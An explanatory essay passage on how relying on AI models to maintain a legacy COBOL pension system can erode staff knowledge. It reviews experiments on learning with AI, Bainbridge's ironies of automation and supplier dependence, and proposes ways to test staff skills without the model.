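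Studying what experts do may capture their knowledge better than asking them to explain it. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, gave a model examples of how novice and expert maths tutors had responded to children's mistakes, and had it infer the experts' method. They then asked five groups of 85 to 99 people with no experience of maths tutoring to write their own responses, giving each group different guidance or none. People who received guidance the model had drawn from real conversations came closer to the experts than those who received guidance written by expert tutors.

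That is encouraging for tacit knowledge, but much of what the model captured was how experts phrase things. An operator would also need records of its experts at work, such as logs of how they restarted failed jobs. The pension fund can no longer collect such records.

### Who gains from each view

Sonar warns that a shortage of COBOL experts is also a shortage of reviewers. The same problem affects documentation, because somebody has to check it. But Sonar also thinks AI agents can teach COBOL well, so it is less pessimistic than the warning suggests.

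Large sums depend on this argument. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's COBOL Bet Shakes Mainframe Economics* reports that IBM's shares closed down nearly 13.2% on the day of Anthropic's statement. According to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Code can help streamline 'cost-prohibitive' COBOL modernization*, IBM replied that moving code can't reproduce decades of integration between hardware and software. IT Brew's *Can COBOL'ers collab with Claude Code?* (2026) includes the response that the code is "the starting point, not the destination", because engineers also have to know how an application recovers and what it runs on.

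IBM sells both mainframes and an AI tool that explains the software on them. Anthropic earns more when operators use its models, and Sonar sells software that checks code. None of these companies makes money from an operator whose staff can manage without its products.

### How staff can end up knowing less

When the pension job produces a wrong total, a programmer without AI has to trace the bad value back through several programs, and may discover along the way that the accounts program also reads the payment file. If a model finds the fault in a minute, the programmer learns little beyond that fault. *Agents That Teach* (2026) uses the term "knowledge debt" for the gap that builds up when an agent makes changes a developer doesn't fully understand, and proposes agents that teach while they work.

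Staff can also stop reading the documentation. If they put every question to a model, only the model reads it, and nobody notices an error such as a false statement that the program rounds every increase.

Finally, managers may stop replacing experts because the system seems well understood. The IAEA's scoring method could encourage this, because a post's position factor can drop from 5 to 4 when some documentation exists, even if nobody has read it. For an expert who expects to leave in the third calendar year from now, the total score would fall from 20 to 16, below the level that requires a dated replacement plan.

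It isn't clear how often AI has this effect on hiring. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that junior software employment may have fallen for other reasons, including interest rates, tax changes and overhiring after 2021.

### Experiments on learning with AI

The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), which randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant. More than half had at least seven years' coding experience, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks with it. The assistant, based on GPT-4o, could write the whole solution if asked. Everybody then took a quiz without AI.

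The group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The difference reported in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster. The largest gap was on debugging questions, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it has little reason to exaggerate this result.

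How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly asked it to find or fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Let it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
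| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Let it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may already have been better learners. But the table suggests that an operator could preserve much of its staff's learning by changing how they use AI.

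In a later experiment, reported in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short Java method themselves, produce another with a chat model and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted faults in all three methods. Participants found 88.5% of the faults in code they had written, 80% in code they had produced with AI and 66.9% in code they had never seen. Yet 18 of the 33 who rated their own understanding gave the same score to the code they had written and the code they had produced with AI.

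The figure for unseen code may be the most relevant one for the pension fund, because its programmers hardly know the monthly job now. Working through the job with a model could leave them knowing more than they do today, though less than if they had done the work alone. But the participants in Oertel and colleagues' study had to write prompts and fit the answers together, which is more than somebody does when they only approve an agent's finished change.

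In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game with either an agent that edits code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, general examples. The agent users built more accurate games in less time, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. All the students then had to add features using only the chatbot. The agent users did slightly better, but apparently because they started from better code, since their advantage reversed when the researchers controlled for that. Students who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less, but agent users still liked the agent.

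*Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) tested a task closer to maintenance work. Fifteen graduate students added features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines, first without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and then with it. Copilot made them faster and more accurate, but their understanding didn't change significantly. They already knew the application a little when they started using Copilot, which could have hidden a loss of understanding. Students who understood more were much more likely to go back and inspect code after writing it.

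In another experiment, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 41% of the students who had used AI couldn't recall a single line they had submitted two days earlier, compared with 4% of those who hadn't used it. The overall gap in retention was the same as at the end of the session, which suggests that the AI users had learned less to begin with rather than forgotten faster.

None of these experiments involved people who had maintained a system for years. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) recruited developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average, but it measured their productivity, not what they still knew afterwards. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, found no study that could show whether understanding recovers, keeps falling or settles at a lower level after years of using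 AI. Most of the experiments also used models that are now old. Better models might explain more clearly, but they would also leave people with fewer errors to learn from.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Concern about losing practice is much older than language models. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where computers were taking over routine control. The argument has four steps:

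1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave people with the rest, including rare and difficult failures.
2. To deal with those failures, people need a good knowledge of the process.
3. They gain that knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and they can recall it quickly only if they use it often.
4. Automation takes away that routine use.

Bainbridge warned that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of former manual workers, which later operators couldn't be expected to have. Watching the computer is no substitute for that experience, because people can't stay alert for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training.

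Some evidence from other fields is consistent with this. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of colonoscopies at several hospitals that had introduced AI to help detect growths called adenomas. After the introduction, doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of procedures done without AI, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed. The paper also cites research on airline pilots, whose hand-flying skills held up better under automation than the thinking that manual flight requires. Shen and Tamkin's debugging result supports the warning about later generations.

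The argument fits the pension fund less well in other ways. Bainbridge's plant worker might have seconds to act, while the fund can hold a payment file for three days. A control computer in 1983 couldn't answer questions about its decisions, whereas people can learn by questioning a model. The fund's staff also know little about the special cases, so they have little knowledge left to lose.

The biggest difference is that a model may also handle the rare failures better than the staff. If so, the fund needs its own staff mainly when the model is wrong or unavailable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and says that people who rely on them may never develop the expertise to step in.

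Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of an organisation that decides how much practice to pay for when an automated checker also looks for errors. With the weakest of three checkers, the organisation catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% just after it fails. With the best checker, those figures are 99.3% and only 21.5%, because the organisation has stopped paying for routine practice. Over the long run, the organisation still misses fewer errors with the best checker (8.8%) than with the weakest (15.0%).

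These numbers come from a simulation, but they show why letting skills fade can look sensible. It lowers the average cost, and the fund finds out what it has lost only if the model fails during the April run.

### Dependence on the supplier

The supplier of a model can also change it or take it away:

- **Retirement.** The supplier withdraws the version that the fund has tested, perhaps halfway through a parallel run. The fund then has to test a replacement on a schedule it didn't choose.
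- **Changed behaviour.** A new version might explain the pre-1991 rule differently or stop mentioning missing dates. Staff can detect some of this by keeping a set of questions with known answers and asking them again after every update.
- **Price.** At a dollar a job, documentation would still be cheap if the price rose tenfold. The fund is in a weaker position if it uses the model for all its maintenance and has nobody else to do the work, although competition between suppliers gives it some protection.
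- **Outages and limits.** In the developer survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 39% said they often hit usage limits before finishing a task. That is a nuisance on most days, but serious if the payment job has failed and the bank's deadline is at noon.
- **Loss of access.** A contract dispute or a new rule about where data may go could end the service altogether. The engineer in the Conffab talk had to use a model hosted in Sydney because the client was in a regulated industry, and that service had only just become available.

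Losing AI suddenly may be worse than losing it as planned. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems with or without AI. When the AI was removed without warning, those who had used it did worse on the next three problems and gave up more readily. Fraction problems are very different from COBOL, but staff who normally ask a model first could react similarly during an outage.

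The fund can reduce its dependence by keeping the documents, tests and scripts on its own computers, in formats that people can read. It could also run a downloadable model itself, as Oertel and colleagues did to protect participants' data. The fund would then be protected if a provider retired its model or raised its prices, or if the internet went down, but it would still depend on a model.

Training people after the model disappears may take too long. If their skill fades by 10% a month and new training takes four months to help, then by Gan and Gan's calculation the fund would need to start with 1/0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 1.37, times the minimum skill to stay above it until the training helps.

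### Measuring what staff know

Staff's results with AI can't show whether they are learning. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) argues that two competitive programmers can produce the same work with AI even though one uses it to practise and the other to avoid practice. The fund therefore has to test its programmers without the model.

It could reuse the test in which programmers predict 20 members' payments, first from the code alone, then with the documentation, and finally with the model. The average number of correct predictions might look like this (the figures are invented).

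| What programmers may use | Before adopting the model | After two years, if knowledge is restored | After two years, if it is replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 9 | 14 | 6 |
| Code and documentation | 10 | 17 | 7 |
| Code, documentation and model | Not tested | 19 | 19 |

The last row is the same in both cases, so a manager who looked only at everyday results would see no difference. If scores rise only when staff have the documentation, the fund has useful records but still depends on keeping them accurate.

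Planted faults test a different skill. Gan and Gan recommend including sound changes as well, because a reviewer who rejects everything would find every fault. They use a standard measure of how well people tell the two apart:

d′ = z(share of faults caught) − z(share of sound changes wrongly flagged),

where z converts each share into a position on the normal distribution. Suppose five programmers each review 20 faulty and 20 sound changes. In the first year, they catch 70% of the faults and wrongly flag 10% of the sound changes, so d′ is 1.81. A year later, they catch 80% but wrongly flag 40%, and d′ falls to 1.09. They find more faults only because they have become more suspicious. With 100 changes of each kind, that drop is probably real, but a test with ten of each could easily mislead.

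The fund can measure recovery on practice days with the model switched off by recording how long a restart takes, whether anybody is paid twice and how often staff need help. Nuclear regulation offers a precedent for requiring regular practice. Gan and Gan report that licensed US reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter and pass an operating test every year. Those who miss the minimum must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return. A similar rule for software staff might require each programmer to trace one fault a month without AI.

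Researchers have tested parts of these methods, mostly on small programs. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), for instance, included timed questions in which people had to run code in their heads.

| Measure | What researchers or regulators already use | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting outputs | Questions about what code does, or what would happen if part of it were removed | Using live legacy systems to test the people who maintain them |
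| Finding a planted fault | Oertel and colleagues' test on short Java methods | Regular tests on a large legacy system, with false alarms counted |
| Recovering without AI | Operating tests for reactor staff; short experiments in which people lose AI help | Using recovery exercises to measure AI's effect on software staff |
| Tracking results over years | Repeated proficiency tests in nuclear power | Gan and Gan's plan for separating lost skill from the effects of practice and training |

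Each round needs new cases, because staff will remember the old ones. The fund should also record who has joined or left, since one good recruit could hide a decline among everyone else. Most importantly, it should hold the first round before it adopts the model, because it can't find out afterwards what its staff used to know.
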